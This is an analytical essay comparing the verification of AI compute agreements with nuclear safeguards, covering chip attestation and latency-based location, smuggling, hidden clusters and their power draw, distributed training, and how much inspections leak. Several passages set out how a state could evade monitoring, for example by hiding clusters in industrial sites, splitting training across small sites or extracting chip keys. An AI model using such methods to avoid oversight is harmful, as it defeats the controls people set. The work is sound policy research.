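A serial number on a label is easy to copy. In the alleged Super Micro smuggling scheme, inspectors saw fake servers with real-looking labels. The secret key a chip uses for attestation is much harder to copy. To check a chip, an inspector sends it a random number and verifies the signature it returns. A dummy can't produce the signature, and a recorded answer won't work because the number is new each time. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* reports, citing The Register, that every Nvidia data-center GPU receives a digital certificate for this purpose during manufacture.

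The same exchange can show roughly where the chip is. Signals in optical fiber travel at about 200,000 km per second, so if the answer arrives after a time *t*, the chip can't be farther away than

maximum distance = 200,000 km per second × t ÷ 2

An answer within 2 milliseconds means the chip is at most 200 km from the server that sent the number. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. An operator can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. Several servers in different places can narrow down the location. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key, because another device near the server could then answer in the chip's place.

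Nvidia offers a tool based on this idea, called Fleet Intelligence. On November 30, 2026, it announced that it would require the tool for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States. The tool is meant to provide location data for US government audits and covers more than 100,000 GPUs, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*. That is probably about 1% of the world's stock or less. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that the GPU count comes from Nvidia and that nobody outside the company has checked it. Nvidia gave no date for the requirement and didn't say what would happen to companies that refuse.

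The chip-tracking software that Nvidia tested in 2025 inferred the country or region in which a chip was running, according to a Reuters report cited in Evertiq's *Nvidia pilots chip-tracking software amid rising smuggling concerns* (2025). Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that this kind of timing-based location method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, which corresponds to an error of only about 0.3 milliseconds in a signal's round-trip time.

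This accuracy is often enough for export controls, where the question is whether a chip has left Malaysia for China. An arms-control inspector would need to know which building the chip is in, because a state could move chips from a monitored data center to a secret one across town without noticeably changing the signal.

A chip also has to be switched on and connected to respond to a location check. Smugglers can leave the software off, and Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer that uses it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Location checks are therefore best at confirming that honest owners still have their chips. If all owners had to respond regularly, inspectors could concentrate on chips that had stopped responding, but they would still have to find those chips.

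Even the manufacturer can have trouble accounting for its chips. A Bloomberg investigation cited by Epoch AI found that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, while Nvidia had cataloged the equivalent of about 86,000 at the company's sites. A nuclear inspector would treat a difference of 50,000 items as a serious anomaly. The difference doesn't prove smuggling, and Epoch AI says it's possible that none of these chips went to China. Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing. Nvidia still stopped selling to the company in 2025 after Megaspeed resisted some of its inspections, but a supplier has no power to search a customer's buildings.

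Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. Chinese companies have rented Nvidia chips in other countries, which US rules generally allowed until the government moved to restrict such access in November 2026. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate doesn't include these rentals. Remote use is a problem specific to chips, because a state can train a model on chips in another country and download the weights, while it needs physical possession of plutonium to build a bomb.

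### Trusting the supplier

China's cybersecurity regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about whether location features could serve as a backdoor giving the United States access to Chinese systems. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia denied it. Even if no backdoor exists, a Chinese operator has reasons to be wary, because an American company issues the keys and runs the servers, and the data are meant for US government audits.

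According to Converge Digest, the Nvidia software that runs on customers' machines is open source and read-only. Outside experts can check what it collects, but they can't check the chip's internal software or circuits in the same way. Attestation through Fleet Intelligence works only on Nvidia's two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, which excludes the H100.

The United States and China could use separate servers, or servers run by a third country, to measure the delays. Either way, both countries would still depend on keys from the manufacturer, whereas IAEA inspectors can identify uranium with their own detectors.

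### Iraq's undeclared program

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it had declared at the Tuwaitha research center near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had spent years trying to enrich uranium in secret, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. The earlier inspections were designed to check only the declared material, and they had found nothing wrong with it.

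At Tarmiya, north of Baghdad, Iraq installed machines that separate uranium isotopes with magnets. Most experts considered this method obsolete because it uses so much electricity. David Kay, who led several of the inspections, later said that buried cables carried power to the site from a 150-megawatt substation several kilometers away. Foreign intelligence agencies hadn't recognized what Tarmiya was for.

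The discovery led to the additional protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997. It lets inspectors visit places with no declared material, usually on 24 hours' notice. An agreement that monitored only declared data centers would have the same weakness as safeguards before 1991, because inspectors could account for every declared chip and still miss a cluster that the state had left off the list.

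### Traces of uranium and of computation

When inspectors suspect secret nuclear work, they wipe surfaces with small cotton cloths and send them to a laboratory. Processing uranium releases tiny particles that settle in cracks and on walls. A particle of uranium oxide one micrometer across weighs about six trillionths of a gram but contains more than ten billion uranium atoms, enough for a mass spectrometer to measure the share of uranium-235 and show whether someone has enriched the uranium.

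Such particles last a long time. In 2020 inspectors sampled a site near Varamin, Iran, where the agency believes the country ran an undeclared pilot plant between 1999 and 2003. Iran had demolished most of the buildings in 2004, but the samples still contained particles of processed uranium.

Swipe results can be hard to interpret. When inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, Iran said they had come with second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. After analyzing parts from Pakistan, the agency concluded that the imported parts explained most of the particles. Swipes alone also can't find a secret site, because inspectors need another reason to go there and permission to enter.

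A data center leaves no particles that would show what it computed. If an operator removed the chips, inspectors might still find large transformers, cooling towers and empty racks, and could estimate how many chips the building had supported. But an empty hall that was used to train a banned model looks the same as one that was used to run a video website. The best time to find a secret data center is while it is being built or running.

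### The electricity a hidden cluster needs

Secret enrichment with centrifuges takes very little power. Modern centrifuges use about 50 kilowatt-hours per separative work unit. Making 25 kg of weapon-grade uranium from natural uranium takes about 5,400 units, so a plant that did this in a year would need on average

5,400 × 50 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 31 kW

Less efficient centrifuges might need two or three times as much power. This agrees with Miller's estimate of less than 100 kilowatts for a plant of about this size, and a supermarket can use more than that.

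An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a whole data center needs roughly twice as much power as its chips alone. For 100,000 chips this gives

100,000 × 0.7 kW × 2 = 140,000 kW, or 140 MW

Real data centers support this estimate. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), xAI's Colossus cluster needed about 300 megawatts for about 200,000 chips in March 2025, or about 150 megawatts per 100,000 chips. Huawei's less efficient chips at Horinger need about 210 megawatts per 100,000 H100-equivalents, even without counting cooling.

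A cluster of 100,000 H100s therefore draws about 4,500 times as much power as the centrifuge plant. But a secret project may not need that many chips. The following table assumes 1.4 kilowatts per H100 and 40% utilization.

| Chips | Power | Computation in one year |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.11 MW | 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP |
| 1,000 | 1.4 MW | 1.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP |
| 8,000 | 11 MW | 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP |
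| 100,000 | 140 MW | 1.3 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP |

An operator willing to wait a year could reach the limit of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues with 80 chips, which need about as much power as Miller's centrifuge plant. At that limit, compute is hardly easier to find than centrifuges. Reaching 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP in the same time would take about 100 times as much power, which would make compute easier to find.

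The number of chips also affects how easily someone could remove them before an inspection. A server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kg, so 100,000 H100s in their servers weigh about 1,600 tonnes, and nobody could clear them out in the 24 hours before an inspection. Eighty chips fit into ten servers with a total weight of 1.3 tonnes, which a truck could take away in an afternoon.

The advantage also shrinks over time. Leading AI supercomputers became about 1.34 times as energy-efficient each year, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*. If this continued for five years, a cluster capable of 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP a year would need less than 3 megawatts instead of 11. The largest clusters would still become easier to see, because their power needs have doubled every year.

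### Data centers from above

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes what satellite images can reveal about a large site. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. Analysts concluded that the building was in use partly because they saw colored fringes around some of its cooling fans. Many satellites record different colors a fraction of a second apart, so a moving fan blade appears in a slightly different place in each color. In later images, the analysts also treated water vapor over the cooling towers and cars parked in front of a building as signs of activity.

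They could estimate the site's power use from its cooling equipment, and they could tell that one part of the campus lacked the cooling typical of AI work. To estimate the site's computing capacity from its power use, they also relied on company statements and on assumptions about which chips Huawei had installed.

Twenty months is a long warning time compared with the days or weeks for plutonium. But Huawei had publicly announced Horinger, so the case shows that analysts can follow a known site, not that they could find a secret one. A state could place a cluster inside an existing industrial complex. A large aluminum smelter can draw several hundred megawatts, so the power lines alone might not reveal another 140. Cooling would be harder to disguise, because the heat has to leave the building. Iraq buried the power cables at Tarmiya, which shows that a state can hide a power supply of this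 size, though satellite images are far better and more widely available now than in 1991.

### Training spread over many sites

A state could split a training run among many small clusters instead of building one large one. In ordinary training, the chips exchange data at every step, so communication over slow connections would take about five years for the trillion-weight model in the earlier example.

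Sites can exchange data less often if each trains its own copy of the model for a while before they combine their changes. If they combined them every 500 steps, the same run would need 200 exchanges instead of 100,000, and these would take less than four days in total. Google DeepMind researchers published a method of this kind in 2023. A year later the company Prime Intellect used a version of it to train a model with 10 billion weights on computers in several countries. That run took roughly 6 × 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, so it is only weak evidence that the method would work for a model that needs thousands of times as much computation. Combining the changes less often can also make training less efficient.

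If the method worked at that scale, 100,000 chips could be spread over 100 sites of 1,000 each. Each site would need 1.4 megawatts, which is ordinary for a factory or a small commercial data center, so satellite analysts would have little reason to notice it. Centrifuges can be spread out too, but they draw so little power that a state gains much less by spreading them out.

More sites also mean more landlords, technicians and deliveries, any of which could reveal the project. If inspectors or intelligence agencies had a 1% chance of discovering each site, independently of the others, they would have a 63% chance of finding at least one of the 100. With a 5% chance per site, it would be over 99%. Finding one site could lead them to the rest, since the sites have to communicate with each other and probably share suppliers.

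Dividing the work also does not reduce the number of chips needed. The state would still need 100,000 chips that no register could trace to it, about 15% of the number that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

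## What monitoring would reveal and to whom

Inspectors would miss fewer hidden clusters and disguised training runs if states let them see more. But inspectors who can see a violation can usually see other things too, and a rival government may learn about them.

### Why states refuse inspections

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit the sites of some tremors. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. Each government had made a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept, knowing that inspections would also create opportunities for espionage. Daley points out that neither number came from a technical expert. The treaty signed later that year did not ban underground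 tests, the kind that required intrusive inspections.

In Daley's summary, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because of a trade-off in monitoring. A state has to see enough to judge whether its rival complies, but the same access can expose the rival's weaknesses, which the state could exploit in a later crisis or war. The problem is worst when satellites and other outside means aren't enough and inspectors have to enter places where permitted and prohibited work go on side by side.

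States have good reason to worry that monitoring could be used to spy on them. In 1999, American newspapers reported, citing officials, that US intelligence had used the UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military.

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe compare technologies by how easily an outsider can distinguish military from civil use and how deeply they are integrated into the civil economy. A quick look is enough if the military version is obvious, as with missile silos, which are large, fixed and visible from above. If the technology is used throughout industry, inspectors also see a lot of unrelated business. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and the factory around it may contain valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. Daley thinks this helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspection system,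 although its negotiators also disagreed about biodefense and export controls.

The following table adds nuclear material and AI compute. Those two ratings are judgments, while the other two follow Daley's summary.

| Technology | Telling military from civil use | Integration into the civil economy |
|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Easy | Low |
| Nuclear material | Fairly easy once inspectors can measure it | Moderate, mostly power and research |
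| AI compute | Large clusters are visible, but their workloads look alike | High |
| Biotechnology | Hard | High |

Monitoring an agreement that limits only the number and location of a state's chips would be fairly similar to monitoring missile silos. Monitoring an agreement about what the chips compute would be much closer to monitoring biotechnology, since one cluster may serve research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programs.

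### What an inspector would learn

With a neutron counter and a gamma detector, an inspector can measure how much plutonium a container holds and which isotopes are in it. The plant's commercial secrets are mostly in other things, such as how it presses powder into fuel pellets, which the inspector doesn't need to know to measure the plutonium. Some information does leak, because the accounts show how much the plant processes and ships.

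States with advanced nuclear industries have worried about industrial espionage. Baker notes that Japan, for example, wanted especially strict non-disclosure rules for inspectors. He also quotes an IAEA report that found no substantiated case of inspectors disclosing safeguards information since 1970, and no complaint of such disclosure from an inspected government. The report is the agency's own account, and it would not include undetected spying.

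In a data center, the evidence an inspector needs to check compliance can be the same information the developer needs to keep secret. To re-run one step of a training run, an inspector needs the code, the data for that step and the model's weights just before it. If the inspector picks step 99,000 of 100,000, those weights are nearly the finished model. *ReplayAudit* (2026) describes a way to check fine-tuning that a customer has outsourced. The current version discloses to the auditor the saved states and batches of data needed for each replay, and hiding them is still a goal.

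Less direct evidence is also sensitive. According to Daley, a monitor could learn from chip inventories, network connections and utilization how fast a state can mobilize its computing power, where its bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work, and how a leading laboratory organizes its training.

It isn't clear how much access an inspector needs. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) tested three illustrative kinds of AI audit. Access to the model's internals was important for some, while for others an auditor with enough data and compute might do equally well with only the model's outputs. Results with minimal access also differed substantially between models, so negotiators who set an access level based on one model could choose the wrong level for another. The tests concerned audits of AI systems in general, not treaty compliance.

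### Checking a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors also encounter secrets of this kind, mainly at centrifuge plants and around weapons. A centrifuge's design is commercially valuable and could help another state make a bomb. Operators therefore have up to two hours to admit inspectors to the centrifuge halls, and can use that time to cover sensitive parts. The additional protocol allows similar "managed access" at other sites, provided that inspectors can still rule out undeclared material. These limits work at centrifuge plants because inspectors can get the evidence they want from the pipes and walls, without having to look inside a centrifuge.

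Baker lists other precautions that made inspections acceptable. The host country examines the inspectors' equipment when it arrives and escorts them throughout the visit. Under New START, the 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors counted the warheads on a missile while soft covers hid their shape.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors could tell them apart with a simple measurement of the neutrons from their warheads, as *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts. The paper contrasts this with AI, where no comparable method can detect a harmful outcome in advance. The contrast is fair for rules on dangerous capabilities, but a limit on training computation doesn't require inspectors to predict harm.

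Verifying that a state has dismantled a particular warhead is harder, because inspectors have to know that the object they are inspecting is a real warhead. They could compare it with a template, such as a weapon taken from a randomly chosen missile. According to *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), the comparison has to expose fakes, recognize genuine warheads and avoid collecting secrets. A radiation spectrum detailed enough to do the first two contains so much data that it is hard to prove none of it is sensitive.

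One answer is an information barrier, a sealed device that takes the full measurement, compares it with the template and shows only a green or red light. But the host might rig the device to show green every time, and the inspector might rig it to store the spectrum. The two sides could build several identical devices and take apart a random sample, but each would still worry that the other might have tampered with the rest. No arms control treaty appears to have relied on such a device for warheads.

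In 2014 the physicist Alexander Glaser and two colleagues proposed a way to check that a warhead is genuine without recording its secret design. Suppose 3,000 neutrons from a beam pass through a genuine warhead at one spot. The host knows this number and secretly preloads the detector there with 7,000 counts. A genuine warhead brings the total to 10,000, and the host chooses the preloads so that every other spot also ends at 10,000. The inspector sees the same number everywhere and learns nothing about the design. A fake that lets through 3,500 neutrons at the first spot gives a total of 10,500, well outside the normal fluctuation of about 100.

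The host could try to preload a detector to match a fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the template and which on the object under inspection. A host who cheats has a 50% chance of getting caught in each round and a 97% chance of getting caught within five rounds.

### Counterparts for computation

Each of these methods has a rough equivalent for AI.

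| Nuclear method | What it hides | Counterpart for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Managed access | Centrifuge design | Visits limited to cables, meters and seals |
| Covers over warheads | Shape, but not number | Commitments to records that stay closed |
| Information barrier | The full measurement | Trusted cluster that reports only an agreed result |
| Preloaded detectors | The secret, which nobody records | Zero-knowledge proof |

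A commitment is usually a hash, which fixes a record without showing it. A bare hash doesn't hide a record that is easy to guess. If the record contains only a chip count below one million, an inspector could hash every possible count within seconds and see which one matches. The operator therefore adds a long random number to the record before hashing it. The operator can also combine a million hashes in pairs, then keep combining the results in pairs until one hash represents all the records. It can later open a single record by revealing only that record, its random number and about 20 hashes. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) is part of a line of work on using cryptography in the same way for warhead declarations.

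The opened record would go to a trusted cluster for re-execution. Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* proposes a data center that both sides have verified and that can run privacy-preserving computations, plus simple verification hardware in the monitored data centers. According to the report, this is possible within a few years if states make a serious effort.

An article in Lawfare argues that code can protect secrets better than people can. Human inspectors remember what they see, whereas engineers can write a program that keeps only its result, and both sides can check every byte of it. The article cites a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic inspected each other's code before running it on private data from several organizations. But the participants all wanted the test to succeed, and none of them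 faced a hostile intelligence service. Reading the code also doesn't prove that the chip executes it as written, which matters when one side distrusts the manufacturer. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* drafts a design that tries to avoid this problem by controlling what information can move in and out, so that the two sides don't need a chip they both trust.

A zero-knowledge proof would let the operator prove a statement about the record without revealing the record, even to a trusted cluster. The inspector could check the proof with much less work than the original calculation took.

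However, the proof has to establish the right statement. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the auditor knows the model's declared architecture, the test texts, a commitment to the weights and a claimed score. The proof shows that the committed model reaches that score, while the weights stay secret. A model could reach the same score after a permitted training run or a banned one, so this wouldn't enforce a cap on computation. The auditor also sees the architecture, which leading AI companies often keep secret.

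*Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes other systems that prove each training step and can combine the proofs into one certificate for a whole run. Such a certificate is closer to what a cap requires, because the number of steps and the size of the model determine how much computation a run uses. Researchers have started with forms of fine-tuning that train only a small addition to the model, because these take less computation to prove.

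The main obstacle to zero-knowledge proofs is the computation they require. A 2024 system, zkLLM, took up to 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion weights. A data-center GPU can run that pass in about a second. Suppose that proving a training step takes 1,000 times as much computation as the step itself. Proving 100 random steps of a 100,000-step run would then take as much computation as the entire run, while re-running them would take 0.1% of it. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more hopeful in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (2026). Even if proofs took little computation, they would cover only the work an operator declares.

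To verify restrictions on research, inspectors would have to look at code that isn't running yet. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests that an AI model could read an organization's code, experiment logs and documents, and report only possible violations to human inspectors. The model would act as an information barrier, but it would be harder to trust than a barrier that uses a radiation detector. Inspectors would have to confirm that the model had reviewed all the relevant code and that nobody had manipulated it into overlooking something.

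### Baker's case that states could accept this

In 2023 Baker compared likely objections to AI verification with objections that negotiators had already overcome in nuclear arms control. He considered rules on training with thousands of specialized chips, with inspectors checking compliance through mechanisms built into the chips. Governments might not want to reveal where their data centers are, but nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Governments might also not want foreign inspectors near sensitive machines, but they accepted such inspections in the nuclear case.

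Baker makes a similar argument about cost. The organization that monitors nuclear tests, for example, had about $106 million for verification in 2020. A cluster of 100,000 H100s costs about $3 billion at $30,000 per chip. Monitoring equipment for that single data center would cost $30 million if it added 1% to the price, and $300 million if it added 10%. The costs would therefore be comparable to those in arms control only if the equipment were cheap, which Baker does make a condition.

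His conclusion depends on two preparations. Researchers would have to develop private, secure and affordable ways to check the chips. States would also have to set up a limited verification system early, with legal powers and precedents that would let them close its gaps quickly once they had the political will. The best nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. For instance, the IAEA inspected only research reactors before it covered all of a state's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers inspected intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones.

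Avellar and Grunewald suggest that export controls could provide such a start, since inspectors could test their methods on smuggling cases and later use them for a broader agreement. They rate remote video inspections as relatively invasive only during setup, and they rate audits of sellers' customer checks as not invasive. But China might not see a system designed to keep chips from it as a first step toward mutual monitoring.

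Baker's first condition assumes that the hardest part of the problem is already solved. His precedent for letting inspectors near secrets is also weaker when applied to AI, because a spy who copies a set of model weights has the model, while one who glimpsed the shape of a warhead still had to build it.

### Daley's case that better monitoring can make agreement harder

Daley accepts that satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis can let states verify more while intruding less, but thinks the software that finds a banned run in the data can also find other things in it. Routine compliance reports could, over time, reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, and records of chip failures could show how reliable a country's computing base is. Combined with satellite images, hiring data and publications, even a narrow report might indicate when the next model is due. A state also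 has to consider what better AI systems might later extract from data it hands over today.

He describes a feedback loop in which a state that fears such inferences provides less data, leaving its rival less certain that it is complying. Politicians and officials in the rival country cite this uncertainty to demand stricter verification, which requires more access and increases the first state's fear of spying. A more capable monitor can therefore make agreement harder to reach.

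An inspector who only learns whether a run exceeded a threshold, such as 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, can still work out the run's size if they may choose a new threshold each time. Each answer can halve the remaining range, so if the run used between 10<sup>24</sup> and 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, ten answers are enough to find its size to within about 0.5%. Negotiators could prevent this by fixing the threshold in advance. Limiting what a rival learns by combining years of answers with its own intelligence would be harder.

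Daley's main remedy is what he calls filterability. The monitoring system should separate the compliance result from everything else, and the inspected state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He wants the agreement's technical body to test how much information leaks when inspectors ask repeatedly or combine sources. He mentions recent work that measured and reduced leakage in six bounded verification tasks, but he doesn't think it shows that a whole system could withstand a hostile state.

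The loop is plausible, but Daley doesn't give a case in which better monitoring technology prevented an agreement, and the history of arms control offers some evidence against it. The Soviet Union rejected inspections in the arms talks of the late 1960s and early 1970s because it feared espionage. Satellites made the treaties possible anyway, because they could count missile silos without anyone entering a base. Satellites would only partly solve this problem for compute, since they can see a data center's cooling towers but not what the chips are running.

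### How much certainty is enough

Daley also draws on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, in which governments, not instruments, determine what counts as adequate. Physicists had shown that a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Both sides of the test ban debate used real science, but opponents of a ban made the most favorable assumptions about how well muffling would work, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught.

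The same argument could easily arise over compute. In the earlier example of 100,000 chips, a balance with a 2% error would reliably reveal a gap of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 90 days. A supporter could call that good enough to detect a training run the size of GPT-4's, and an opponent could answer that it would probably miss a single run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. More accurate meters wouldn't settle the dispute.

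Daley suggests that experts from both sides test the equipment together before governments commit to positions, using threat models agreed in advance and publishing their confidence intervals. An international group of seismologists did something similar for nuclear tests and developed much of what later went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, but their work took two decades, which is far too long for AI.

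### Who would be inspected

Full IAEA safeguards apply to states that have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five states keep theirs and doesn't require them to accept the same inspections. Those five volunteered to accept safeguards on their commercial nuclear plants, mainly because other states feared that inspections would put their own industries at a disadvantage. A compute agreement that exempted the leading powers in this way would leave out most of what it was meant to monitor, since most of the world's AI compute is in the United States and China.

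The superpowers' inspections of each other are a closer precedent. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) describes how thirty American inspectors lived next to a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah owned by a private company, Hercules. According to Baker, neither side's inspectors could enter the factory they were watching.

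Inspectors could track missiles by watching trucks because a missile is too big to leave a site unnoticed, but model weights can be sent out over a network cable. On-site inspections under these treaties were also infrequent, with annual quotas of 10 to 28. A cluster that can perform 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP in seven hours could complete many such runs between visits, so inspectors would mostly check the instruments they had left behind.

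Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that when bilateral treaties provide for inspectors, states inspect each other in 95% of cases, while multilateral treaties use an institution's inspectors about 47% of the time. In their data, all ten clauses that protect satellites and similar means of surveillance from interference come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. The United States and China could agree on similar clauses for data centers, such as by promising not to hide cooling equipment from satellites.

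The Chemical Weapons Convention is probably the best model for monitoring private companies. Its roughly 100 inspectors are international civil servants who visit commercial chemical plants in countries including the United States and China. Ansari reports that other researchers see its controls on the ingredients of chemical weapons as a strong analogy for controls on compute. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would base a new AI organization on it, especially in how it works with industry, but warn that dual use is a harder problem for AI. A GPU cluster can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, whereas sarin has no civilian use.

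The United States accepted these inspections with reservations. Its law forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad and lets the president refuse a challenge inspection on national security grounds. One state can demand a challenge inspection at any site in another, but no state did so in the convention's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that states are reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful patron, and propose that unusual compute activity trigger inspections automatically. No state would then have to make an accusation, but false alarms from the sensors would lead to inspections of companies that had done nothing wrong.

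Companies would also worry about where inspectors might work next. International inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, by the same researchers' figures, and senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspector who had spent two years in one company's data centers would be a valuable hire for its competitors.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would send all reports, monitoring data and inspection results to both the United States and China, and its technical body could not filter or withhold any of them. This would make it hard for the body to hide a violation from either country. But a smaller member of the coalition would have to show both countries the details of its data centers, and American and Chinese companies would have to accept a rival government receiving the details of theirs. Daley proposes almost the opposite, a jointly run secretariat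 that receives only narrowly specified records.

Domestic inspectors could reduce how much foreigners see. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* cites this as a precedent for full-time auditors at AI organizations. If each government inspected its own companies, the companies' secrets could stay in the country, but each government would need a way to check that the other's inspectors were doing their job. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) leaves open how the United States and China could do this, and warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes may hold up an agreement before technical limits do.
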